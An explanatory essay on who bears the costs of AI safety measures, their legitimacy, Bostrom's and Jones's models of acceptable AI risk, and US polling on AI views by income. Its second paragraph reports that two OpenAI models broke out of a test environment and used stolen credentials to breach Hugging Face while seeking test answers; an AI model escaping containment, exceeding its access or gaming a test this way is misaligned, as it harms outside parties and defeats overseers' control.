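# Distributional stakes and the legitimacy of AI risk reduction policies

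## What do AI safety measures cost, and who pays?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety measures are rules and actions meant to lower the chance of severe harm from AI systems. They range from a duty to publish test results to a halt in development. Much of the argument about them concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most safety measures apply first to the few companies that train the most capable systems, called frontier models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The measures also impose costs on many other people, including lost money, time and benefits, and both the costs and the gains are unevenly distributed. A person's stake in an outcome is what that person expects to gain or lose from it, given how gains and losses are actually distributed.

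A lack of safety measures can also harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face had to detect and contain the intrusion on its own. The damage was small, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

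### From disclosure to a pause

Disclosure is the cheapest measure. A developer publishes an account of what could go wrong with a model, what precautions it took and what incidents occurred. The cost is mostly staff time and legal review, and companies and their shareholders pay nearly all of it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercial models. That support suggests that the burden on a large company is light.

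Under mandatory testing, independent evaluators probe a model for dangerous abilities. In the more intrusive version, they work inside the company with an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. The developer pays fees, supplies computing time and releases its model later. Where the state employs the evaluators, taxpayers pay as well. Much of the cost is fixed, so it is no lower for a small firm. An audit priced at $2 million (an invented figure) would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue but might put a ten-person startup out of business. Customers who would have bought the startup's cheaper product would then be worse off too.

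Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. If officials hold back a product, the developer can lose all the income from it, and the people who wanted to use it lose access. Americans saw something close to this in the summer of 2026, without a licensing law. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan reported, and OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and divide access to it into limited tiers. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that limiting access to the best American models could undercut the president's AI strategy. Countries without an AI industry have a different complaint. Their hospitals and firms buy access from abroad but have no vote in the country that limits it, and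 their only alternative is another foreign supplier.

A required wait between models restricts research more than sales. For a fixed period after training a model, the developer may not use it to help build the next one. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of designing their successors. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect of the shorter wait using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These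 estimates come from a single forecasting model of a process that nobody has yet observed in full, so they indicate only the rough scale of the delay.

A four-month delay still matters to some people. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions in the September essay that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If that forecast is roughly right, a delay would make very little difference to a healthy thirty-year-old, but a seriously ill patient may die before a cure arrives. It is less clear whether workers would gain or lose. Those who build data centers or hold shares in their AI employer lose from a delay, while those whose jobs AI would take over gain months of wages.

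A pause, in which companies stop developing more capable models, is the costliest measure. Shareholders lose the return on chips and buildings bought for models that companies can no longer train, and everyone else goes without whatever benefits those models would have brought until the pause ends. It could last a long time, since the treaty that the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want would have no end date, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out. A pause also needs policing across borders. Anthropic concluded that a meaningful one would take agreement among several well-funded developers in several countries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Taxpayers would pay for the inspectors, and poorer countries would wait longer for the benefits of new models despite having no part in the decision to pause.

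### The 2026 debate on pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting whatever the others do. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and staff to rivals that continue to advance the frontier.

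At the end of July 2026, about 1,200 employees of frontier companies described the same trap in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

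Amodei went further in September and called for a slower pace. On November 30 he set out five principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement (the wait of 60 to 90 days), and government authority over the pace of the frontier. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that government would also have the power to block training or release. The package covers almost everything on the scale from disclosure upward except a general pause, which Amodei called "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not get there first, AI's benefits are great, and AI can be built safely.

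Anthropic's conduct gives some idea of what a company loses by slowing down alone. It committed to waiting 14 days, not 60. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had listed its shares only that month, and they had since dipped below the offer price. It did delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A law that binds every developer at once would remove most of the competitive penalty, but new models would still arrive later, a burden that customers and patients would share with investors.

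It is unclear whether the proposed wait would make AI much safer. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock find only about four months of extra time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks even a year or two is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that getting the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. The mathematician Olle Häggström called Anthropic's promised fortnight "lame" in the subtitle of *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

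The best-known objection from the other side is that the plan amounts to regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest members shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, made this charge within hours of the November essay. VandeHei and Allen reported that Sacks wrote that the rules create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and do not work for the many small models that businesses adapt to their own needs. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks had made the accusation before and had also mocked the idea of a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driver's licenses.

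Sacks has a point about fixed costs, at least for testing and licensing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification requires, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. The wait, by contrast, burdens the companies that Sacks accuses of writing the rules for themselves, because a startup that adapts other people's models has no frontier model of its own to hold back.

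The charge also concerns motive, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic may well gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Yet *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas and that compliance should not shield companies from liability. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for the opposite, though stating a principle is easier than writing a bill. Liability also affects who pays, because without it the victims of an AI accident bear the loss themselves.

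A person can distrust Amodei's role without distrusting regulation. Dave Karpf, a scholar of internet politics, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

### Who has the right to decide

Karpf and Amodei disagree less about the content of the rules than about the authority behind them, which is usually called legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a policy or institution has the right to bind them, and surveys can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether the policy or institution actually has that right, which is a matter for argument. The two can differ, because a majority can accept a rule that wrongs a minority, or resent a rule that a fair process produced for good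 reasons. Support is different from both. For example, many taxpayers dislike a tax and would vote against it without doubting that parliament may levy it.

Political scientists also sort legitimacy by where it comes from. Fritz Scharpf, writing largely about the European Union, separated input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from results that serve them. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between participation and results is open, accountable and fair to those it affects.

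The events of 2026 show that a safety measure can meet one of these standards and fail another. On September 29 the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. No legislature voted on it, so participation gives it little legitimacy, whatever good it does. An elected government imposed the summer's restrictions on new models, but in Nolan's account it did so with few rules and little transparency, which is a failure of procedure. A delay that Congress passed after open hearings would meet both objections but might still do too little to reduce the risk. Legitimacy is also hard to base on results, because when a safety measure prevents a catastrophe, people see only what they gave up. Some campaigners have included participation in the measure itself. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on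 superintelligence that would last until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in", the AI Safety Newsletter reported.

### Three ways of expecting little

Some safety measures require people to give something up now to protect what they have and what they hope for. Many people think they have been given a poor share of both. Whether they will support such a measure, and whether it is legitimate if they don't, depends on what they expect little from.

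A simple inequality helps to keep the cases apart. Suppose that someone judges a measure by self-interest alone. Let *V* be what this person would lose in a catastrophe, *r* the amount by which the measure lowers the chance of one, *B* the value to this person of the AI benefits that the measure delays or prevents, and *c* the person's share of the other costs, in taxes and higher prices. The measure is worth having, for this person, if

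*r* × *V* > *B* + *c*.

Someone who gets little from present institutions (insecure work, poor health care, no savings) may see little worth protecting. That lowers *V* and weakens the case for the measure, although *V* also includes the person's life and family, which may be worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one. Someone who expects little from AI has a low *B* and loses almost nothing from delay, which is a reason to support the measure. Someone who distrusts the rule-makers may oppose the measure even with a great deal to lose. If the rules mainly protect the large companies, *r* will fall short of what officials promise, and *c* may be higher than they claim. This person may also object that the rule-makers have no right to decide, which the inequality leaves out.

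One person can fit all three descriptions. A warehouse worker with a bad landlord, no expectation that AI will bring anything but a layoff, and no faith in Congress or technology companies has a low *V*, a low *B* and a low *r*. Knowing that all three are low isn't enough to predict whether that worker will support safety measures. Nor is a poll that finds low earners more worried about AI than high earners, unless pollsters also ask what worries them. The effect of remedies on support is also hard to predict. A dividend from a public wealth fund that holds shares in AI companies would give people more to lose in a catastrophe, but also a reason to want the next model sooner.

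## Should people with less to lose accept more AI risk?

The fullest argument that people with less to lose should accept more AI risk is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper on how soon the world should launch superintelligence. Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. He assumes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On that view, extinction is bad because it kills everyone now alive, and the loss of future generations doesn't make it worse. Bostrom adopts the view only for this paper and leaves an analysis that counts future generations for another time.

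Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, while some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced heart disease may have only months to live without an operation. The operation could kill the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and most people now alive will die within decades. He expects a superintelligence that shares human goals to cure diseases and reverse aging.

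His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 more years to live. With it, he assumes, everyone would permanently face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. The threshold would fall to 33% if a successful launch added only 20 years of life.

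### Why the old and the poor might be in a hurry

A government or company could also launch later, after researchers have made the system safer. The cost of waiting is that people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, and *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best.

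People who are old or sick should want an earlier launch because they may not live to see a later, safer one. Suppose that launching today carries a 50% risk and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then about four months for someone with 10 years left to live, about nine years for someone with 40, and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom's tables use the average of 40 years, and the other two figures come from putting different life expectancies into his formula.

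A fuller version of the model discounts the future by 3% a year, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and gives each additional year of life slightly less value than the one before. With the same 50% risk and rate of progress, the best delay for the average person is 8.4 years, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. It falls to 1.1 years if the starting risk is 20%. Very long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and safety work is slow.

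Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study, so he favors moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In his model, safety tests also make people better off on average, because developers can adjust the launch date to the results. His argument counts mainly against early or very long delays. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programs, and says that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

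Poverty matters here because it lowers quality of life, and someone whose life is hard loses less by dying and gains more if AI brings abundance. So Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are "old, sick, poor, downtrodden, miserable" should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. He also considers that poor countries have younger populations, whose members might have more years left and so more reason to wait. Their youth narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy between rich and poor countries but does not close it.

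All of this concerns people's interests, and Bostrom warns that their stated preferences may differ. Groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or about how good life would be afterward. A grandparent may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake. Some people misjudge their own interests, and others give the answer that sounds respectable. A poll in which poor people were more cautious about AI than rich people would not refute him, although a government could learn a good deal from it about whose support to expect.

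### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on who receives the gains. Put the value of a person's future on a scale where death in a catastrophe is 0. Let *V*₀ be the value of that future without advanced AI, and *V*₁ its value if advanced AI goes well. The highest risk worth taking is

1 − *V*₀/*V*₁.

Bostrom's 97% comes from the same formula, with a *V*₀ of 40 years and a *V*₁ of 1,400 years. Suppose instead that *V*₁ is 100 for everyone. Ana is comfortable and has a *V*₀ of 40, so she should tolerate a risk of up to 60%. Ben is poor and has a *V*₀ of 15, so he should tolerate up to 85%. But if Ben gets none of the gains, his *V*₁ is also 15, and he should tolerate no risk.

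Even an uncertain share could justify Ben in accepting a high risk. If he had a 26% chance of reaching 100 and would otherwise stay at 15, his future with AI would be worth about 37 on average, and he should tolerate roughly the same 60% risk as Ana. A critic of Bostrom therefore has to show that the poor will probably miss out, not just that they might.

Ana and Ben may also disagree about a safety measure. Suppose that it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points but otherwise leaves each of them 0.5 worse off on the same scale. If Ana's future is worth 40, the lower risk is worth 0.8 to her, so she gains 0.3 overall. If Ben's future is worth 15, the lower risk is worth 0.3 to him, so he loses 0.2 overall. On self-interest alone, he should support the measure only if someone compensates him by more than 0.2. Ana could do this, and any transfer between 0.2 and 0.3 would leave both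 of them better off. If the measure cost them equal amounts of money, Ben would need more compensation, because a dollar matters more to him.

If Ben expects nothing from AI, he should reject any gamble on it and also be unwilling to pay much for safety. These attitudes are consistent because he gains nothing from the gamble, and a safety measure that slightly reduces the risk is worth less to him than the money it costs. If he expected a full share of the gains, the future at stake would be worth 100 to him and the same measure would be worth 2, four times its cost, assuming it does not delay the gains.

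### Does priority for the worse off favor speed?

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that this view strengthens the case for launching AI sooner. The worse off have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, and the old and sick among them are less able to wait for the risk to fall. A policymaker who gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off should therefore want an earlier launch than one who weighs everyone's interests equally.

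The example of Ana and Ben supports this only if Ben shares in the gains. If both would reach 100 and their interests count equally, the highest risk worth taking for the pair is 72.5%. If Ben's interests count three times as much as Ana's, it rises to about 79%. But if Ben stays at 15, the highest risk worth taking is 52% when their interests count equally and 41% when Ben's count three times as much. Giving priority to the worse off then favors caution, because it gives more weight to a person who bears the risk and gains nothing from it.

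Whether prioritarianism favors speed also depends on whether the extra weight is based on how people fare now or on how their lives turn out. The calculation above, like Bostrom's argument, gives more weight to people who are badly off now. A prioritarian could instead hold that each further gain matters less the better off a person ends up. The gain from 40 to 100 then counts for less, while a catastrophe removes the part of welfare that matters most. If the moral value of a person's future is the square root of its welfare, for instance, the highest risk worth taking for Ana and Ben falls from 72.5% to 49%, even though both share fully in the gains.

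It is also unclear whether the old or the young are worse off. The old have fewer years left, but they have already had more. Bostrom considers the view that a life is more or less complete at about 70, so later years add little. If that is right, the young have the most to lose, and giving priority to the worse off supports a much later launch. He rejects the view, partly on the evidence of Tsevat and colleagues, who interviewed hospital patients aged 80 and over in the 1990s. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

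That finding also counts against part of Bostrom's argument. If very ill people will give up hardly any time for better health, they do not value their present lives much less than healthy ones. Illness still gives them a reason to hurry, because they may die soon, but the finding weakens the case that they have little to lose.

### Growth against extinction

Economists have reached a similar conclusion about the poor by studying consumption rather than lifespan. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a model in which each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a small chance, δ, of killing everyone. Society should continue as long as

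δ × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If δ is 1%, it is worth continuing until *v* reaches 10. If δ is 2%, the limit is 5. The average American is already past it, so society should stop at once. Jones made up both values of δ to illustrate the trade-off.

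*v* rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less and less to their welfare while an extra year of life does not lose its value. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how steeply the returns to consumption diminish. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. With δ at 1% and γ at 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a total extinction risk of one in three. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%.

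Jones points out that people at different incomes should therefore feel very differently about AI. When γ is 2, his formula gives *v* = 7*c* − 1, where *c* is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. *v* is then 2.5 for someone who consumes half the average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. At a yearly risk of 2%, the poorer person should want to continue but the average American should not. At 1%, the average American should want to continue but the richer person should not. When γ is 1, the poorer person's *v* is 5.3 and the richer person's is 6.7, and all three people should make the same choice at either risk. So the claim that the rich should be more cautious depends on strongly diminishing returns to consumption.

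A poor person's *v* is low mainly because additional consumption does so much more for someone who has little. In this version of the model, someone who consumes half the average gets only a sixth less welfare from a year of life than the average American does, but their *v* is less than half as large. A poor person has a strong reason to gamble only if winning would raise poor people's consumption, which it always does in Jones's model because everyone's consumption grows at the same rate.

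Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the extinction risk comes at launch. In *The Economics of p(doom)* ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask the same question for a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity. They assume that AI would raise growth to 30% a year. The table gives the highest one-off risk worth taking in each model.

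| How fast returns to consumption diminish | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, 10% growth and death rate halved | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ about 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| γ = 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | about 0.001% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

Growiec and Prettner's main result is 0.28%. This is far lower than anything in Jones's model, even though they assume much faster growth, because they take people to be much better off already. Their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. When γ is 1.5, people therefore already have 99.5% of the greatest welfare that consumption could give them, so almost no risk is worth taking to gain the rest. Jones instead sets the value of life to match estimates for the United States. When γ is 2, his average American has about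 86% of the maximum and so has more to gain. Economists cannot easily settle which is closer to the truth, because nobody has observed how much welfare people would get from consumption hundreds of times higher than today's.

Growiec and Prettner leave inequality out of their calculations, so their planner decides for a world in which everyone consumes the same amount. But the same formula implies that poorer people would tolerate more risk. A person living on a fiftieth of the average would tolerate a risk of about 2%, which is seven times the main result but still far from the risks Bostrom considers acceptable.

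Most of that difference comes from longevity. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the acceptable risk from launching AI rises from 4.9% to 29% if the launch also halves the death rate. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, so a rich person who would never risk death for more money might risk it for a much longer life. If AI's main benefit is medical, people's interests should differ more by age and health than by income. A wealthy 80-year-old could then have a stronger reason to want AI soon than a poor 20-year-old.

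Jones's model does not include the option of waiting while researchers reduce the risk. Houlden (2024) added that option and, after correcting a coding error in August 2025, found cases in which pausing first is the best choice.

### Will the gains reach the poor?

In Bostrom's models, everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. He acknowledges that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but he treats the question of who benefits, as opposed to when, as outside the paper's scope. Yet the argument that the old, sick and poor should accept more risk depends on the assumption that they would get the longer life. They would bear the full risk on the day of the launch but might wait years for the treatments.

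Bostrom notes that medical advances made before superintelligence would need long trials and then time to spread around the world. If treatments developed afterward faced similar delays, the people with the most reason to hurry would be the most likely to die waiting. At the constant death rate his model uses, someone with a life expectancy of 10 years has a 37% chance of surviving a 10-year lag between a successful launch and access to treatment.

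Some benefits may spread faster. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points out that the latest AI models already reach poor countries quickly, and gives the example of a regular ChatGPT user in Benin. But supplying a chatbot to one more person costs little, whereas medical treatment requires clinics and staff, and sharing AI profits requires someone with the power to tax them.

Even an AI that aims at human welfare has to add up the welfare of different people in some way, and Growiec and Prettner show that the usual ways of doing so lead to very different outcomes. An AI that maximized average welfare might simply maximize total consumption, regardless of who gets it. They therefore consider bad outcomes for many people plausible even if AI does broadly what its makers intended.

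### Children and future generations

Bostrom thinks concern for family gives roughly equal reasons for and against delaying AI. A grandparent may want to delay it for the sake of the young, who can wait, but young people also care about their parents and grandparents, who have less time left. His view may be right for relatives who are alive today, but it doesn't cover people who are not yet born.

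Häggström, the mathematician who called Anthropic's promised delay lame, objected to this omission in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He wrote that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's analysis leaves out this preference, even though Häggström is an existing person. He also accused Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the paper's reckless conclusions, since Bostrom can say that they follow from the person-affecting view and are not his own recommendations.

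The omission makes a large difference. Suppose Ana and Ben each put a value of 900 on the survival of humanity after them, in addition to the value of their own futures, and both would share fully in AI's gains. The highest risk worth taking falls from 60% to 6% for Ana and from 85% to 8.5% for Ben, so the gap between them shrinks from 25 percentage points to 2.5. If people care a great deal about what happens after their deaths, rich and poor should therefore want nearly the same policy.

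The same concern explains why many people would reject an assumption in both models, that a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Jones makes the same assumption but says that many people feel the two are different. They have good reason to, because if 10% of people die, the rest can still rebuild and have children.

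Counting future generations does not always favor caution, however. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only raises consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk to about 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. But this result comes from comparing using AI now with never using it. If society can wait and launch a safer system later, future generations lose very little from the delay. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction.

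Another response, from the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, is that only short-term consequences are reasonably predictable, and that people should be very reluctant to accept policies that do great and concrete harm to those now alive for the sake of speculative benefits. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to know what a delay would do for the distant future. It is less persuasive against a parent who simply wants the family to continue, since extinction in the next few years would certainly prevent that.

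### Nobody agreed to the gamble

Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent at all, even though a heart patient can refuse surgery. He accepts that asking everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes consent from a "solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts the models' assumptions about what people want. He suggests that most people would think it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, but he offers no survey to support this guess.

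In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. He added that the actual outcome will probably depend on processes that are not "maximally legitimate", whatever philosophers recommend. Though incomplete, the reply is reasonable, because a calculation of people's interests is useful to them whoever decides, and it is not meant to settle who has the right to decide.

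Unlike heart surgery, which each patient can accept or refuse, a launch exposes everyone to the risk, including people who would have refused it. By Bostrom's own formula, a person with 10 years to live and a person with 60 should want launch dates more than a decade apart, so they can't both get the date they want. Growiec and Prettner think a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the choice, and that these people seem unusually willing to accept existential risk.

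Delay also raises a problem of consent. If a majority of healthy adults voted to wait 10 years, some people who are now dying would lose, without their consent, whatever chance they had of a cure. Häggström's majority rule protects most people from a gamble they do not want, but gives no special protection to the minority for whom waiting is the greater danger. Contractualist philosophers believe that each person is owed a justification for the risks that others impose on them. Whether they are right is a separate question from how the majority would vote.

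## How do views of AI differ by income, education, age and gender?

Poor people have a self-interested reason to gamble on AI only if they will share in its gains. Polls can't show whether they will, but they can show what people expect, and in the United States people with higher incomes are more likely to expect a share. The most detailed figures are in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Interviewers called random telephone numbers from March 19 to 23, 2026, and questioned 1,397 adults. They asked whether AI will "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives, in education and in health care. They also asked how AI is likely to affect the number of job opportunities, and whether the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

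| Group | More good than harm in daily life | More good than harm in health care | Fewer job opportunities | Government not doing enough to regulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 34 | 43 | 70 | 74 |
| Income under $50,000 | 26 | 34 | 72 | 74 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 38 | 47 | 76 | 74 |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 37 | 46 | 71 | 77 |
| Over $200,000 | 52 | 66 | 63 | 75 |
| Four-year degree | 40 | 50 | 73 | 80 |
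| No four-year degree | 31 | 39 | 68 | 71 |
| Men | 42 | 51 | 65 | 72 |
| Women | 26 | 35 | 74 | 75 |

Americans in the richest households are twice as likely as those in the poorest to expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life, and nearly twice as likely to expect this in health care. The two middle income bands hardly differ from each other. Views on regulation vary much less with income, with 74% to 77% in every band saying that the government is not doing enough to regulate AI.

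### How much a subgroup can tell

Quinnipiac reports a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, meaning that about 95 samples out of 100 would give a result within 3.3 points of the true figure if chance were the only source of error. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so a subgroup a quarter the size of the full sample has twice the margin. Pollsters also count some respondents more heavily than others to match the population. This weighting widens the margin further, because it leaves the sample only as precise as a smaller unweighted one. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February, of whom 127 had heard nothing about AI. After weighting, results for those 127 were only as precise as results from 97 unweighted respondents, with a margin of error of up to 10 points.

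Quinnipiac's tables do not give the number of respondents in each income band. If the poorest band made up a fifth of the sample and the richest a tenth (both shares are invented), their margins of error would be about 7 and 10 points, and the margin for the difference between them would be about 12. The gaps of 26 points for daily life and 32 for health care are well above that. The agreement on regulation is less certain, because the true figures could differ by 10 points even though the poll found 74% and 75%. An earlier Quinnipiac poll gives the agreement some support, since 69% of the poorest band and 65% of the richest said in April 2025 that the government was not doing enough.

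### What low-income households expect

In that earlier poll, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), interviewers asked 1,562 adults the same question about daily life. The gap between the poorest and richest income bands was 34 points then and 26 a year later. It narrowed because richer households became less optimistic. The share expecting more good than harm stayed at 26% in the poorest band, but fell from 49% to 37% among households earning $100,000 to $200,000 and from 60% to 52% among those earning more. The drop in the richest band is small enough to be chance. The health care figures can't be compared in the same way, because interviewers in 2025 asked about "medical advances", which sound more appealing than health care in general.

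In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, lower-income adults were less likely than middle-income adults to expect AI to benefit them personally over the next 20 years, but no more likely to expect harm. Respondents could also say that the good and bad would be equal or that they were not sure. A positive effect was expected by 17% of lower-income, 22% of middle-income and 34% of upper-income adults, and a negative effect by 32% of both lower- and middle-income adults. Lower-income adults were more likely to be unsure, at 27% compared with 16% of middle-income adults. Quinnipiac's interviewers offered only two answers, and 60% of the poorest band chose more harm than good, but some of those people may have had no firm expectation.

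Higher-income voters also viewed AI more favorably in an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% of those in households earning $100,000 or more had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

One possible reason is experience with AI. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 38% of people in the poorest band volunteered that they had never used AI tools, against 7% in the richest. Among workers, 11% of the poorest band and 62% of the richest used AI in their jobs. In the 2025 poll, 74% of people who used AI very often expected it to do more good than harm in daily life, against 20% of those who never used it. These figures don't prove that using AI makes people more hopeful, because people who expect AI to help them have more reason to try it. Hope also hasn't risen as use has spread. Between the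 two polls, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic grew from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting more harm than good in daily life grew from 44% to 55%.

### Who do people expect to gain?

In a YouGov (2026) poll of 1,549 U.S. adult citizens, conducted for The Economist from May 9 to 11, 64% thought it slightly or very unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone, and only 8% thought it very likely. More than half of workers surveyed by Groundwork, a progressive policy group, and the polling firm Ipsos said that workplace AI would "only or mostly benefit business owners and executives", according to Common Dreams.

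People who doubt that AI will benefit everyone also tend to be more pessimistic about AI overall. In the YouGov poll, 55% of those who thought gains for everyone were likely felt optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, while 69% of those who thought such gains unlikely felt pessimistic. Either belief could lead to the other. The question about shared gains also doesn't cover respondents' own prospects. A software engineer with stock options, for example, may expect to do very well from AI but doubt that everyone will.

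Worry about jobs varies less by income than hope does. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs that they or their families depend on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. Quinnipiac asked workers only about their own jobs, and 30% in the lowest income band were at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their job obsolete, compared with 21% in the highest. Poorer people are somewhat more likely to expect a loss from AI and much less likely to expect a benefit, so they are closer to the Ben who stays at 15 in the earlier example than to the Ben who reaches 100.

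### Education, gender and race

In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, people with a four-year degree were more hopeful about AI's effect on daily life than people without one (40% to 31%), but they were also more likely to say that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI (80% to 71%). This complicates the idea that people who expect to gain from AI will resist rules on it. People without a degree were more often unsure about regulation, and more of them thought the government was already doing enough (16% to 9%).

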